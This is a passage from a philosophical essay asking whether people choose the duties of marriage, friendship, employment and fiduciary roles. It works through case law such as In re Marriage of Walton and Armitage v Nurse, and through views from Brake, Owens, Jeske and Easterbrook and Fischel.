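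The California Supreme Court later drew another contrast with contracts, in *De Burgh v. De Burgh* (1952). If one party to a contract commits a serious breach, the other no longer has to perform. If marriage worked the same way, a husband's affair would free his wife from her duty of fidelity. The court called the analogy "deceptive", partly because a divorce court has to consider the public interest in marriage as well as the wrongs each spouse has done.

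*Behind the Law of Marriage* (2015) traces the American version of this doctrine to an 1852 treatise in which Joel Prentiss Bishop declared that marriage was a status and not a contract. According to Matsumura, people have conceived of the two as opposites for over a century, but the sociologist Max Weber had already described agreements that are both. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he distinguishes purposive contracts from status contracts. A purposive contract covers a particular exchange, such as the sale of a horse, and leaves the parties' positions in society unchanged. A status contract changes a person's whole legal and social position, as when someone becomes another's wife, adopted child, comrade or slave. Weber thought that many of the oldest contracts were status contracts, and that purposive contracts spread with markets and money.

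Marriage fits Weber's description of a status contract very well. This suggests why the law might decide what the status involves, though it doesn't settle who should. Being someone's spouse can affect tax, inheritance, immigration and who makes decisions in a hospital. Tax officials and hospital staff need to know what a spouse is without reading each couple's private agreement. That is a good reason to standardise the duties and powers that outsiders rely on, but not domestic arrangements such as who cooks.

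### When the law changes after the wedding

If the law decides spouses' rights "from time to time", the terms of a marriage can change after a couple has entered it. Robert and Norma Walton married in California in 1948 and separated 21 years later. The Family Law Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, let courts dissolve a marriage because of irreconcilable differences, without proof that either spouse had done anything wrong. Robert petitioned for divorce on this ground that October. Norma agreed that their differences were irreconcilable but wanted a legal separation rather than a divorce.

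She lost, and then appealed. Her main arguments and the court's replies, written by Kaufman, in *In re Marriage of Walton* (1972), were roughly these:

| Norma's argument | The court's reply |
| --- | --- |
| The new law impairs her marriage contract. | Marital rights aren't contractual rights in the constitutional sense. Even if they were, people who enter a relationship the state controls accept its power to amend the rules. |
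| It takes away her vested interest in being married. | Nobody has a vested interest in the state keeping the same grounds for divorce. |
| It is unfair, because a guilty spouse can now divorce an innocent one. | This may be true, but it is a question for the legislature. |

In another case from the same year, the California Court of Appeal's *In Re Marriage of Silvers* (1972), the change in the law affected a wife's claim to property. Both spouses had sought a divorce for extreme cruelty, and the case was ready for trial in July 1969. The old law allowed the court to give an innocent spouse more than half of the couple's shared property, but the new law had replaced that rule by the time of the trial in February 1970. The wife argued that her husband's cruelty had already given her a right to the larger share. The court answered that such a right vests only with a final judgment.

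The reply to Norma's contract argument matters most for hybrid views, because it is meant to base the state's power on what she accepted in 1948. It resembles Daniels's claim about doctors and HIV, but it requires more foresight. Anyone might expect divorce law to change a little in twenty years, but probably few brides in 1948 expected that a husband would one day be able to divorce his wife without any fault on her part.

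A better defence of the court's result, which doesn't depend on consent, is that legislatures need to be able to correct bad terms for people who are already married. If couples kept the terms they married under, a woman who married when the law subordinated wives to their husbands would have stayed subordinate for as long as the marriage lasted. This defence fits the trigger account, on which spouses have the duties of their position as it now stands. But it doesn't answer Norma's complaint of unfairness, since a legislature could have the power to change the rules and still owe something to people who had relied on them.

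Norma lost a protection but did not acquire a duty, so her complaint is not the voluntarist's. The voluntarist would object more to a law that, for example, made existing spouses liable for each other's medical debts. One could answer that anyone who disliked the new duty could now get a divorce. Leaving a long marriage to avoid a debt is drastic, but changing the terms of marriage is somewhat less troubling when divorce is easier.

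Moral duties don't change with the statute in the same way. If Robert vowed in 1948 to stay until death, the Family Law Act meant that Norma could no longer use his vow, or her own good conduct, to stop the divorce, but it did not release him from the vow. The judges didn't have to decide whether he still had a moral duty to stay after the marriage had broken down.

### What couples can now write for themselves

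Couples now have more control over the legal terms of marriage than *Maynard* suggests. Courts used to distrust agreements about divorce because they thought these encouraged it. In *Pereira v. Pereira* (1909), for example, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a husband's agreement to pay his wife a fixed sum, in place of all her property rights, if he later gave her grounds for divorce and they divorced. In *In re Marriage of Dawley* (1976), the same court upheld a premarital property agreement between two people who had not expected their marriage to last.

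The Uniform Premarital Agreement Act (1983), a model law that about half of the American states have adopted in some form, lets couples decide who will own what and change or give up support after a divorce. It also sets limits:

- The agreement can't reduce a child's right to support.
- If giving up support would leave a spouse dependent on public assistance, a court can order the other spouse to pay anyway.
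- A court won't enforce the agreement against someone who signed involuntarily, or against someone who signed grossly unfair terms without adequate information about the other's finances.

The first two limits protect people who didn't sign. They resemble the care home manager's inability to release Tom from staying awake.

Other limits are harder to explain that way. In *Borelli v. Brusseau* (1993), a man who needed constant care after a stroke promised to leave his wife certain property if she nursed him at home. She did, but he left most of his estate to his daughter. A California appeal court refused to enforce the promise, reasoning that a wife already owed her husband such care and so had given him nothing new in return for the property. A dissenting judge thought this view of marriage was out of date and that spouses don't have to do the nursing themselves. I think the dissent was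 right to question what the duty requires, since people who agree that spouses must make sure each other is cared for could still disagree about who must do the work.

The husband's moral position is easier to judge. He wronged his wife by breaking a serious promise that she had relied on, even if no court would make his estate pay.

Courts also refuse to enforce some duties that couples try to add. In *Diosdado v. Diosdado* (2002), a couple had agreed after the husband's affair that either of them would pay the other $50,000 for any future infidelity. He was unfaithful again, but a California court would not enforce the payment because doing so would have brought fault back into divorce. He may still have had a moral duty to be faithful, and to pay.

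Couples have more freedom over many of their moral duties than over their legal ones. Two spouses who sincerely agree to an open marriage don't wrong each other by having other partners, because each owed fidelity to the other and each has released the other from it. Custom makes fidelity only something like a default term. Other duties are closer to what Moreau calls the core of a role. If two people marry for a visa and agree never to help each other, they are married in law, but it is doubtful that they have taken on the moral role of spouses. So a hybrid view fits the law of marriage better than its morality, where the practice seems to fix a fairly small core of duties and couples settle much of the rest.

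### Two packages in Louisiana

Private agreements are a poor way to make a marriage harder to leave. In *Hull v. Superior Court* (1960), a trial court had blocked a final divorce decree over what was at most a breach of contract. The California Supreme Court held that this violated public policy, which does not discourage ending marriages that have failed.

Couples who want a stricter marriage can instead choose a covenant marriage, which Louisiana became the first state to offer in 1997. Its two packages differ mainly in how people enter and leave:

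| | Standard marriage | Covenant marriage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the wedding | A marriage licence | A licence, counselling and a signed declaration |
| If problems develop | No general duty to seek counselling | A duty to take reasonable steps to save the marriage, including counselling |
| Divorce without proof of fault | After living apart for 180 days, or a year with minor children | Usually after living apart for two years |

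A covenant spouse can divorce sooner by proving certain serious wrongs, such as adultery or physical abuse. Married couples can also convert to a covenant marriage.

Louisiana's civil code gives all spouses duties of fidelity, support and assistance. The rules for covenant marriage add that spouses owe each other "love and respect". No court could make someone love their spouse, so this added duty is best understood as a moral one that the legislature has written down.

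Couples who choose between the packages have a real but limited choice about content. They can't, for example, take the counselling without the longer wait. They also can't be sure of keeping the package they chose. A later legislature could amend it, and a spouse who settles in another state can generally divorce under that state's law, much as David Maynard did when he went west.

### Should people be able to assign each right separately?

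Brake thinks the state should stop offering marriage as a fixed package of rights and duties. In *Minimizing Marriage* (2012), she proposes "minimal marriage", in which people decide how many others to include, what kind of relationship to have, and "which rights and responsibilities to exchange with each" (quoted in Toscano 2013, *Elizabeth Brake*). Suppose Ruth shares a home with her brother, trusts her oldest friend with medical decisions, and has a partner abroad who needs a visa. Ordinary marriage law lets her marry only her partner and ties many legal benefits to that relationship. She could instead give each person the right that suits their relationship under minimal marriage.

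Brake's argument, which she first set out in *Minimal Marriage* (2010), starts from political liberalism, the view that laws should not rest on contested ideas about how to live:

1. The state may not justify marriage law by appeal to a contested ideal of the good life.
2. The preference for a couple who exchange one complete set of rights rests on such an ideal.
3. Caring relationships are primary goods, meaning things that people need whatever their plans are, so Brake concludes that justice requires legal support for them.
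4. So the state should support caring relationships between adults without favouring that form.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Toscano finds the argument insightful but points out that it relies on Brake's commitment to the kind of liberal state John Rawls described. Someone who thinks a state may promote valuable ways of living could accept everything Brake says about care and still support keeping marriage as it is.

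Other critics accept the liberal starting point. In a review of *Minimizing Marriage*, Wedgwood reports Brake's view that any more restrictive form of marriage would be illiberal and unjust. He had already defended a different view in *The Fundamental Argument for Same-Sex Marriage* (1999), where he argued that marriage has a social meaning. People share a rough understanding of what married couples do and expect, and many couples want others to understand their relationship that way. A couple can't create this meaning alone, because it depends on what everyone else takes marriage to be. Wedgwood returned to the subject in *After Marriage*, a 2016 collection that Brake edited.

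According to this reply, a fixed set of rights and duties is part of what many couples choose. If Ana tells her colleagues that she has married Luis, they know roughly what she has committed to. If "married" could mean anything from sharing a house to naming someone for hospital visits, she would have to explain. Brake can answer that Ana and Luis would still be free to exchange every right with each other, and that families and churches could still recognise traditional marriages. But private recognition might not be as widely understood as a familiar legal form.

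But the reply doesn't require every term to be fixed. Couples can already change their property terms with a prenuptial agreement, and their neighbours still know what it means that they are married. A state could keep marriage as a standard package and also let Ruth assign particular rights to her brother and her friend. This would solve most of her practical problems and keep the public form that Ana wants. Brake would probably still object that the state was favouring one way of living by giving it a name and a ready-made set of rights.

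## Do friends choose their duties to each other?

Friends have no wedding or civil code. If a hybrid view is right about friendship, an informal practice has to set friends' duties as the law sets those of spouses, and it isn't obvious that it can. People often become friends without deciding to, and then work out for themselves much of what they owe each other. This makes friendship an awkward case for both of the hybrid view's claims, that people choose to enter the relationship and that something other than their choice fixes its duties.

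### Becoming friends without deciding to

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasts making a friend with joining a club. He says that joining a club takes one deliberate act, while friendships develop gradually and people don't think of any single step as committing them. Faggion (2020) quotes this passage in *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations*, and Scheffler took his own remark about friendships and clubs from the same passage.

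Dworkin thought that the duties of friends don't depend on choice or consent. He called them associative obligations, the responsibilities that a social practice attaches to membership in a group, such as the responsibilities of family, friends or neighbours. Voluntarists, who think people must take on such duties voluntarily, have to identify the act by which friends do so.

Few people promise their friends what they promise a spouse, so explicit promises can't explain the duties of friendship. Tacit consent does little better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons argues that doing or not doing something counts as consent only if the person knows that the situation calls for consent, it is clear what would count as giving it and by when, and the required act or omission is not extraordinarily burdensome. Nobody could say when a new friend would have to object. The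 encyclopedia adds that some people dislike any contractual model of friendship because friends, as Aristotle held, care about each other for the other's own sake. This dislike seems to be common. *The Friendship Contract*, an essay in the magazine *Comment*, describes a popular tweet asking how to talk a friend out of turning all their friendships into explicit contracts. Most replies expressed horror at the contracts.

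The philosopher Diane Jeske, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, sets out a better answer for the voluntarist. People can commit themselves through a series of acts over time, even if no single act is morally significant. Each act is voluntary because they could have declined it, so their duties still come from their choices. According to a review of her book *Rationality and Moral Theory*, Jeske herself thinks intimate relationships are a fundamental source of moral reasons, but only if people entered them voluntarily.

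To test this answer, suppose Marcus and Wen meet at an evening class. He drives her home one week because it is raining, the next because he wants to hear the end of a story, and the week after because her car won't start. By spring she has told him about her divorce, he has told her about his drinking, and each has the other's spare key. Marcus has never thought of this as a friendship. Then Wen goes into hospital and asks him to visit.

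Most people would probably say that Marcus owes her a visit, and that a classmate who never spoke to her does not. But it isn't obvious how his choices could create this duty, because free choices don't automatically add up to a commitment. Owens (2017), in *Habitual Agency*, describes someone who goes for a walk on Monday for the sunshine and exercise, on Tuesday to get away from work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has a habit of walking every day, but he never made a decision about the future and has no duty to walk on Saturday.

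Marcus, however, formed his habit with somebody else. He accepted Wen's confidences and her key, offered his own, and let her count on him. People generally understand these exchanges as part of becoming friends. This is like Millum's account of how people become parents, except that the acts are spread over several months. So the practice also helps to settle who has entered a friendship, because custom is part of why swapping keys means more than sharing a car.

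Marcus's failure to notice creates a further difficulty. Phelan points out in *Rethinking Friendship* that acquaintances often become friends without either of them realising it until later. If people acquire the duties of friendship only when they know they are doing so, as degree 2 of Owens's scale requires, then Marcus has none yet, and inattentive people generally owe their friends less, which can't be right. A voluntarist could reply that Marcus only needs to know the relevant facts, not apply the word "friend" to them. He knew that Wen confided in and relied on him, and he could have pulled back at any point without much trouble.

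This reply wouldn't work if Marcus had only been polite. Suppose he never told Wen anything about himself and took her key because refusing seemed rude. He should still keep her secrets, and perhaps he should have been more honest with her, but she is wrong to think he is her friend. So the voluntarist's answer is plausible in both versions, but it relies on a weak notion of commitment, since even when he confided in Wen, Marcus never meant to bind himself to anything.

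### What friends work out between themselves

Owens calls the duties of friends "obligations of involvement", a category that also includes those of acquaintances, neighbours, and hosts and guests. Taylor explains that becoming involved with someone creates new ways of wronging them and removes some old ones. Wen could now reasonably feel hurt if Marcus moved to another city without telling her. But he can let himself into her kitchen and make tea, which would have alarmed her in the first week of the class.

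On Owens's view, as Bennett explains it, people incur duties to each other by beginning a friendship, and their shared habits then determine what those duties are. Suppose two friends have gone running together every Sunday for two years, and one of them stays in bed without sending a message. She has let her friend down, though neither of them ever promised to come. Two friends who run together only when they happen to meet in the park don't owe each other a message when they stay home.

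Owens thinks friendship depends on blame in a way that some other valuable relationships don't. Rivals may owe it to each other to try hard and play in the right spirit, and one might feel contempt for a rival who doesn't bother. But a rivalry can be valuable without anger at such failures. Friendship is different because it involves loyalty, and in *The Value of Duty* Owens argues that bonds of loyalty are part of what makes friendship good for people.

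Bennett finds this plausible but doubts that Owens has fully explained why it is true. In *Friendship and Reasons of Intimacy*, Jeske argues instead that reasons to care for a friend come from the friendship itself, not from its value or anybody's attitudes. This is closer to how friends think. Marcus visits Wen in the hospital because she is his friend, and he would sound very strange if he told her that being obligated to come was good for him. But Owens is trying to explain why friends have such duties at all, and he can agree that a good friend doesn't think about this when deciding to visit.

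Phelan gives a more detailed account of how friends change what they expect of each other. Two strangers who live in the same city already share many norms about how to behave. He argues that they become friends by changing some of these norms between themselves:

- **Adding a norm.** They come to expect to talk about their love lives, which neither of them discusses with other acquaintances.
- **Dropping a norm.** They tacitly agree that the usual rule against casual swearing doesn't apply to them.
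- **Adjusting a norm.** They still respect each other's personal space, but they stand closer together than strangers would.

Friends usually change the norms of their friendship without discussing it. For example, a man might tell his friend a dirty joke. If she laughs and adds to it, they have changed a norm, but if she frowns, he shouldn't try again soon. Phelan thinks this power to refuse is essential. Two enemies who regularly insult each other also come to expect insults, but neither gave the other any say in it.

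Friends can have much more specific rules than a general practice could provide. According to Taylor, the rules of a practice are coarse because many people have to learn them by watching each other. But two people who meet every week can learn that one of them hates surprise visits and the other hates the telephone.

Jeske goes further in *Are Obligations of Friendship Role Obligations?* and denies that being a friend is a social role. She thinks that treating it as one would diminish what friendship adds to people's lives, because friendship matters partly because two people construct it apart from society's expectations. If no social practice determines any of the content of friends' duties, a hybrid view of friendship is false.

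This seems too strong, because some norms apply to new friends before they have negotiated any. Phelan himself separates the norms that a particular pair has negotiated from those that a culture applies to friends in general, such as defending a friend who is under attack. If Marcus sat in silence while the rest of the class mocked Wen, he couldn't excuse himself by saying that they had never discussed it. Custom also gives friends permissions. *"I Thought We Were Friends!" Friendship and the Normativity of Influence* notes that friends may offer advice when a mere acquaintance may not. These duties and permissions look like defaults, which apply until the friends change them.

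But the defaults are vague. Faggion argues that the idea of an associative obligation can't account for precise moral obligations. For example, being Wen's friend gives Marcus a reason to support her while she is ill, but it doesn't determine whether he should visit once or every evening. He has to work that out from their history together, or Wen can tell him.

### Why friendship is a poor guide to other roles

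Moreau sets friendship aside because she thinks philosophers who treat it as typical misunderstand other roles. One of her examples is what grown children owe their parents. North Americans often think of these duties as similar to those of close friends, which suggests that a daughter and her parents can decide together how much she does. But in Chinese families, filial piety traditionally includes a duty to obey one's parents on all important matters for as long as they live. A daughter who finds this too much can't get out of it by showing her displeasure.

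Moreau also thinks that the comparison with friendship hides how heavy some duties are. Owens often discusses a convention that Italian parents let their children live at home until they marry, and he thinks being bound by it is valuable for its own sake. Moreau replies that Italian fathers only have to allow this, while the mothers clean the grown child's room, cook the child's favourite food and stay available to give advice. Someone who always cooked for her friends could complain or stop inviting them, but a mother whose whole society expects her to do this is much less free to object.

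If Moreau is right, friendship is also limited as evidence for hybrid views. It suggests that people can acquire duties they never explicitly accepted. But friends, unlike people who freely take on a role with fixed duties, have so much say in their duties afterwards that a voluntarist has little to object to.

### Two agreements

Friends can change some of their duties to each other, though their control may have limits. Suppose Hana and Joel have each moved house three times in four years, and they agree never to help each other move again. Many people expect this help from their friends, but Hana and Joel have released each other from it, much as spouses can release each other from fidelity. They are still friends, and Hana has no complaint if Joel doesn't help with her next move.

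Suppose Hana's landlord throws her out with a day's notice and she has no money for movers. Joel could hardly refuse to help by pointing to their agreement, because they made it with ordinary moves in mind. He might keep to the letter of it by paying for a van, but he has to do something. The agreement ruled out one way of helping, and he still has the broader duty to help.

Kofi and Bea make a more drastic agreement, that each may repeat anything the other says to anyone. Whether this ends their friendship depends on what they meant by it. Perhaps Bea writes a gossip column and has warned Kofi to tell her only what he would be happy to read in it. They go on playing tennis, and he takes his troubles to someone else. Phelan would still call them friends, because he counts even colleagues who enjoy having lunch together but never meet outside work. Close friends need to be able to confide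 in each other, so Kofi and Bea have probably lost a close friendship and kept a more casual one.

The agreement would end even the casual friendship if it also let them harm each other. Suppose Bea learns that Kofi is ill and knows that his employer would fire him if it found out. If the agreement permits her to print this because it makes a good story, then Kofi has accepted that she doesn't have to care what happens to him, and it is hard to see how she is still his friend. If he could rightly feel betrayed, then the agreement didn't cover this case.

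These cases suggest that friends can change almost all of their duties to each other if both want to. They can't remain friends without some concern for each other's welfare and enough loyalty not to sacrifice each other for trivial gains. Even these requirements differ from a mandatory term such as the minimum wage, which still binds people who agree to ignore it. Kofi and Bea can give up their special concern for each other by ceasing to be friends.

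A practice probably doesn't determine this core either. Customs could change so that nobody expected friends to lend money or carry boxes. But two people who were indifferent to each other wouldn't become friends just because everyone started calling them friends. Jeske's view is most convincing here, because the need for concern seems to come from what friendship is.

One friend acting alone has less power to change the duties of a practice than two friends who agree. If Bea decided without Kofi's agreement that keeping secrets was a nuisance, she would still wrong him by repeating his. She could warn him not to tell her any more, but she would have to keep the secrets she already knew, even after the friendship ended. Custom and the pair's own habits can therefore hold Bea to duties she no longer wants. Kofi can release her from most of them, but not from keeping a secret he passed on about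 his sister.

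## Who fixes the loyalty owed by employees and professionals?

Employees have less say over their duties than friends, who work out most of theirs as they go along. A new employee may bargain over her pay, but the law gives her a duty of loyalty even if her contract never mentions it. Lawyers and trustees usually owe a stricter loyalty. They are fiduciaries, meaning people who hold discretion over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit.

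### What a job offer leaves out

Suppose Priya takes a job buying food and wine for a restaurant. She and the owner agree on her salary, hours and tasks. They don't discuss whether she may accept a weekend in Bordeaux from a wine merchant, or whether the restaurant will repay her if she buys lemons with her own money. Even so, the law usually requires her to get the owner's consent before accepting the trip, and requires the restaurant to repay her for the lemons.

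Gaps like these are hard to avoid. Dukes and Streeck argue in *From Industrial Citizenship to Private Ordering?* (2020) that a contract can't fully describe a job in advance when technology and business keep changing, so it has to give the employer some authority to direct the work later. The table shows who usually settles the main terms of a job in Britain and the United States, though the details vary by place.

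| Term | Who usually settles it | Default or mandatory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and hours | The employer and the worker, or a union | Negotiable within legal limits |
| Tasks | The contract in outline, then the employer's instructions | Negotiable |
| The employee's loyalty | The law, with help from custom | Default, but hard to change |
| Repaying the employee's expenses | The law | Usually default |
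| The employer's duty to preserve trust (England) | Judges | Default in principle |
| The employer's duty to take care for safety | The law | Mostly mandatory |
| Minimum wage | The legislature | Mandatory, but the parties may agree on more |

Under the English duty to preserve trust, an employer must not, without good reason, behave in a way likely to destroy the confidence between employer and employee. The parties can agree to exclude this duty, although a prospective employee would find it odd if an employer asked to do so.

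Kleinberger (2011) describes the law here as a system of "categories and consequences". If Priya is the restaurant's agent, she owes it loyalty and it must cover certain of her costs, even if neither party has thought about these duties. Custom mainly helps to apply the rules. For example, whether she may keep a box of chocolates at Christmas depends partly on what people in her trade consider ordinary politeness.

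Not every employee owes the same loyalty. English judges don't usually treat ordinary employees as fiduciaries. They expect a cook not to pass the restaurant's recipes to a rival, but they don't expect him to put the owner's interests first in everything connected with his work. American agency law is stricter, at least as written.

### What a principal can agree to

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main American rules. Judges often follow the Restatement, although it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Employees count as agents whose principal controls how they do their work.

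Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship. The next few sections apply this to common temptations. While Priya works for the restaurant, she may not:

- take a benefit from a supplier because of her position
- act for the seller, or be the seller, when the restaurant buys something
- compete with the restaurant, although she may prepare to open her own after she leaves
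- use the restaurant's property or confidential information for her own purposes or anyone else's

Section 8.06 lets the principal consent to any of these. Suppose Priya wants to buy fish from a company she owns with her brother. The owner's consent is valid only if Priya acts in good faith, deals fairly with him, and tells him every fact she knows or should know that would reasonably affect his decision. So she must disclose her share in the company and that another supplier charges less. She can leave out facts he already knows or has said he doesn't want to hear.

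His consent must also be fairly specific. It can cover one purchase, or a type of purchase that he could expect in the ordinary course of her job. Permission to buy from her brother's company at market prices would probably be specific enough, but permission to put herself first whenever she likes would not. So the owner can give up nearly every particular protection, but he can't release Priya from her duty to be honest and fair with him when she asks for his consent. According to an official comment to the same section, if someone may act for another without regard to the other person's benefit, the relationship isn't agency at all.

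The parties may have more control over loyalty than this suggests. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its main drafter), distinguishes consenting to disloyalty from agreeing on what the agent's job covers in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). An agreement about the job can be much vaguer than consent, and it can be valid even if one side withheld important facts from the other.

In one of DeMott's cases, the auction house Christie's sold an unsigned painting that its owners attributed to the American painter Carl Wimar. The buyer refused to pay because of doubts about the attribution, and Christie's cancelled the sale after two experts failed to support it. The owners claimed that Christie's had been disloyal, but they lost because they had signed an agreement that let it cancel at its "sole discretion" if the sale might expose it to liability. The court held that the decision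 to cancel fell outside the work Christie's did as their agent, so its duty of loyalty didn't apply. An agent can evidently avoid much of the duty of loyalty by having the agreement define its job narrowly at the start.

Market practice can also count as consent. A photographer who specialised in baby pictures sued her agency for accepting them from other photographers too. The court rejected her claim because a picture agency must offer customers a choice, and she knew how the business worked. However, an agent can't defend disloyalty by showing that the principal would have agreed if asked. Priya therefore wrongs the owner by secretly buying fish from her own company, even if the fish is good.

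DeMott concludes that the parties to an agency relationship enter it by consent, but the law imposes the agent's fiduciary duties. A large exception is the scope of the job, which the parties define themselves.

### What a trustee cannot escape

Trustees hold property for other people, and English law lets a trust deed relieve them of much of their responsibility. Paula Armitage was 17 in 1984, when a settlement put farmland and £30,000 in trust for her. Her trustees employed a company owned and run by her mother and grandmother to farm the land. Three years later the land sold for £175,000 less than its value in the settlement. Paula sued, alleging among other things that the trustees had failed to supervise the company and had never properly asked why the land had lost so much value.

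In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997, reported 1998), clause 15 of a trust deed protected each trustee from liability for any loss unless it resulted from "his own actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett, in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, had to decide whether a deed could go this far. He accepted that trustees owe their beneficiaries an "irreducible core of obligations", because if beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce, there is no trust. But he thought this core contained only the duty to act honestly and in good faith for their benefit, and not duties of skill, care, prudence or diligence.

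The clause therefore protected a trustee who was lazy or even grossly negligent, and one who knowingly exceeded his powers in the honest belief that this was good for Paula. It did not protect a trustee who knew he was acting against her interests or didn't care whether he was, even if he gained nothing. It also did not let a trustee buy the land and keep it. Paula could have had such a sale set aside even if he had overpaid, because she would have been reclaiming her property, not suing for a loss.

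Paula lost on this point because her lawyers had alleged carelessness but not dishonesty. Still, the clause did not give the trustees permission to be careless. Millett agreed that a trustee who relied on it to justify what he was about to do would lose its protection, because he would be acting recklessly. It seems best to say that the trustees still had a duty to take care, but that Paula couldn't make them pay for breaching it.

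Millett acknowledged a widespread view that these clauses had gone too far, especially for professional trustees who charge for their services, but he left any reform to Parliament. Jersey had already passed a law in 1989 that gives no effect to clauses excluding liability for gross negligence. Clarry (2014), in *The irreducible core of a Guernsey Trust*, describes a continuing debate over how far such clauses should reach. The duty of honesty may well follow from what a trust is, much as concern for each other follows from what friendship is. But Jersey bars clauses that English law left in place, and both have trusts, so the concept of a trust doesn't determine whether a deed may excuse gross negligence, and a legislature or court has to decide.

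### Has employment gone back to status?

The English legal historian Henry Maine wrote in *Ancient Law* (1861) that progressive societies had moved "from Status to Contract". He meant that people's rights had once depended on their position in a family or household, and now depended increasingly on their own agreements. Arthurs finds in *Developing Industrial Citizenship* that early Canadian history seemed to support this. The colony's workforce had included indentured servants and tenant farmers. By about 1900 nearly everyone was a free worker or an agricultural entrepreneur, and a wage earner could legally accept almost any terms.

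Legislatures and unions then restricted those terms, and some scholars concluded that the movement had reversed. Vinogradoff, in *Rights of Status in Modern Law*, thought Maine's generalisation could no longer be maintained. He described a status as a mixed set of rights and duties that attach to a personal attribute, such as being a priest or a husband. Being an employee looks like a status on this definition, because Priya's right to a minimum wage and her duty of loyalty have little in common except that both come with her employment.

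Dukes and Streeck similarly define status as the rights and duties people have because they belong to a social category. They think employment always needs some status, because contracts leave much unspecified and workers have to consent to their employer's direction. After the Second World War, "industrial citizenship" met this need by giving workers rights to collective representation and a part in management decisions. Dukes and Streeck argue that employers have since made status more private by shaping it through the contracts they offer. So even if employment has moved back towards status, legislatures don't necessarily decide what that status involves.

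The labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund agreed that the law imposes many terms on employers and workers, but denied that this was a return to status in Maine's sense. Maine had reserved the word for conditions that don't result from agreement, even remotely. Priya has an employee's rights and duties only because she took a job, unlike a serf's son, who had a serf's duties from birth. Dukes and Streeck report that, for Kahn-Freund, the law recognised no employment relationship until employer and employee had agreed on a contract. Similarly, according to an abstract in Legal History Blog's *Schmidt revisits Maine's modern law* (2017), talk of a return to status gives the word meanings Maine never contemplated.

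Kahn-Freund seems right about this. Unlike a law that assigns duties at birth, a law that adds terms to an agreement leaves people free not to make the agreement. That difference is most of what hybrid views offer the voluntarist. By the same test, marriage isn't a status in Maine's sense either, although American judges have long called it one.

But he didn't think this made workers free. In a passage that Mummé (2013) quotes, he says the relation between an employer and an isolated worker begins in "an act of submission" that the idea of a contract conceals. Someone can agree to a job without having a realistic alternative, so the fact that they agreed doesn't show how much weight their agreement deserves.

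### Whose choice matters when a client hires a lawyer?

Suppose Farah's landlord is trying to evict her and she hires a lawyer, Greg. Her choice starts the relationship, but the profession's rules determine most of what Greg owes her, including duties to keep her secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and let her decide whether to settle. Greg accepted these rules when he joined the profession, though Farah has probably never read them.

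Voluntarists ask whether the person who has a duty did something to take it on. Greg did, by joining a profession with known rules and then taking Farah's case. Farah's choice of Greg could not give him these duties by itself, because then she could acquire a lawyer just by picking a name from a directory. Her choice helps to explain why he owes loyalty to her and not to her neighbour, but we need his own choices to explain why he owes it at all.

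A fiduciary relationship can exist without the consent of the beneficiary, the person it serves, according to a Canadian Supreme Court judgment quoted in *What If Fiduciary Obligations Are Like Contractual Ones?* (Klass, 2016). Under the judgment, however, the relationship always depends on the fiduciary's undertaking, an express or implied commitment to act in the beneficiary's interests.

| Relationship | Did the person served choose it? | Did the person with the duties choose it? |
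| --- | --- | --- |
| Client and hired lawyer | Yes | Yes, by joining the profession and taking the case |
| Defendant and court-appointed lawyer | Not always | By joining the profession, but perhaps not this case |
| Child and trustee | No | Yes, by accepting the trust |
| Child and parent | No | Philosophers disagree |

Paula Armitage belongs in the third row. A lawyer and then a judge approved the settlement on her behalf, but her trustees could have declined. Klass doubts that every fiduciary relationship begins with the fiduciary's consent, because courts have held that parents are fiduciaries and it isn't obvious that parents acquire their duties by giving an undertaking.

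Greg chose the relationship, but it is less clear that he chose its duties. Klass compares some fiduciaries to members of Congress. Federal law makes it a crime for members to take bribes, and they acquire this duty voluntarily by taking office. But they run for Congress because they want the powers of the office, not the duty that comes with them. Executors and guardians are often in the same position. A paid financial adviser is different because her client is partly paying for her loyalty, so taking on the duty is part of her side of the bargain.

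Klass uses Owens's scale to describe this difference. When the law creates a role, many of its duties belong at degree 2, where people need only know that the role might bring new duties. A few belong at degree 3, where people take on the duty intentionally. Greg's duties probably include both kinds. He may have gone into law because he liked arguing, and regarded the rules as a nuisance. But when he takes Farah's money, he knows that she is paying for someone who will be on her side.

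### Are fiduciary duties just contract terms?

Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, deny that there is anything special about Greg's loyalty. Applied to his case, their argument is roughly this:

1. Farah wants to keep her home, but she can't specify in advance everything Greg should do, and she can't easily tell whether he is doing it well.
2. So she relies on a general duty of loyalty instead of detailed instructions.
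3. When a dispute arises, a judge should work out what this duty requires by asking what the two of them would have agreed if bargaining had cost them nothing.
4. Judges should fill gaps in any contract this way, and terms that the parties actually agree on take priority.
5. So fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms, and they have "no moral footing" of their own.

In support, Easterbrook and Fischel point out that a client can knowingly hire a lawyer who has a conflict of interest, and that partners can agree to let each other compete with the partnership. They also warn that stricter duties may not help the people they are meant to protect. A court couldn't make tenants better off by requiring every flat to have three bedrooms, because landlords would charge for the extra rooms. Likewise, if judges demanded more loyalty than clients were willing to pay for, lawyers would raise their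 fees.

This account explains default terms well, including why loyalty differs so much between jobs, since a restaurant and its buyer would agree on different terms from a client and her lawyer. It has trouble explaining the duties that the parties can't waive. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, notes that Easterbrook and Fischel said the parties could vary every rule of trust law in advance. That is false, because no trust deed can free a trustee to act in bad faith.

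Sitkoff also favours an economic approach, but gives two reasons for mandatory rules. Such rules protect people from giving up things that a well-informed principal would almost never give up. They also keep legal categories clear, so that outsiders who deal with a trustee know what a trustee is. In *McNeil v. McNeil*, a Delaware case he discusses, a trust deed barred courts from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The court reviewed them anyway, because a trust without a legally binding obligation would be a trust "in name only".

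The court enforced the trust and ignored the clause, which the need for clear categories doesn't fully explain. It could have kept the categories just as clear by ruling that there was no trust and that the trustees owned the property outright. Its decision makes more sense if it aimed to protect the beneficiaries.

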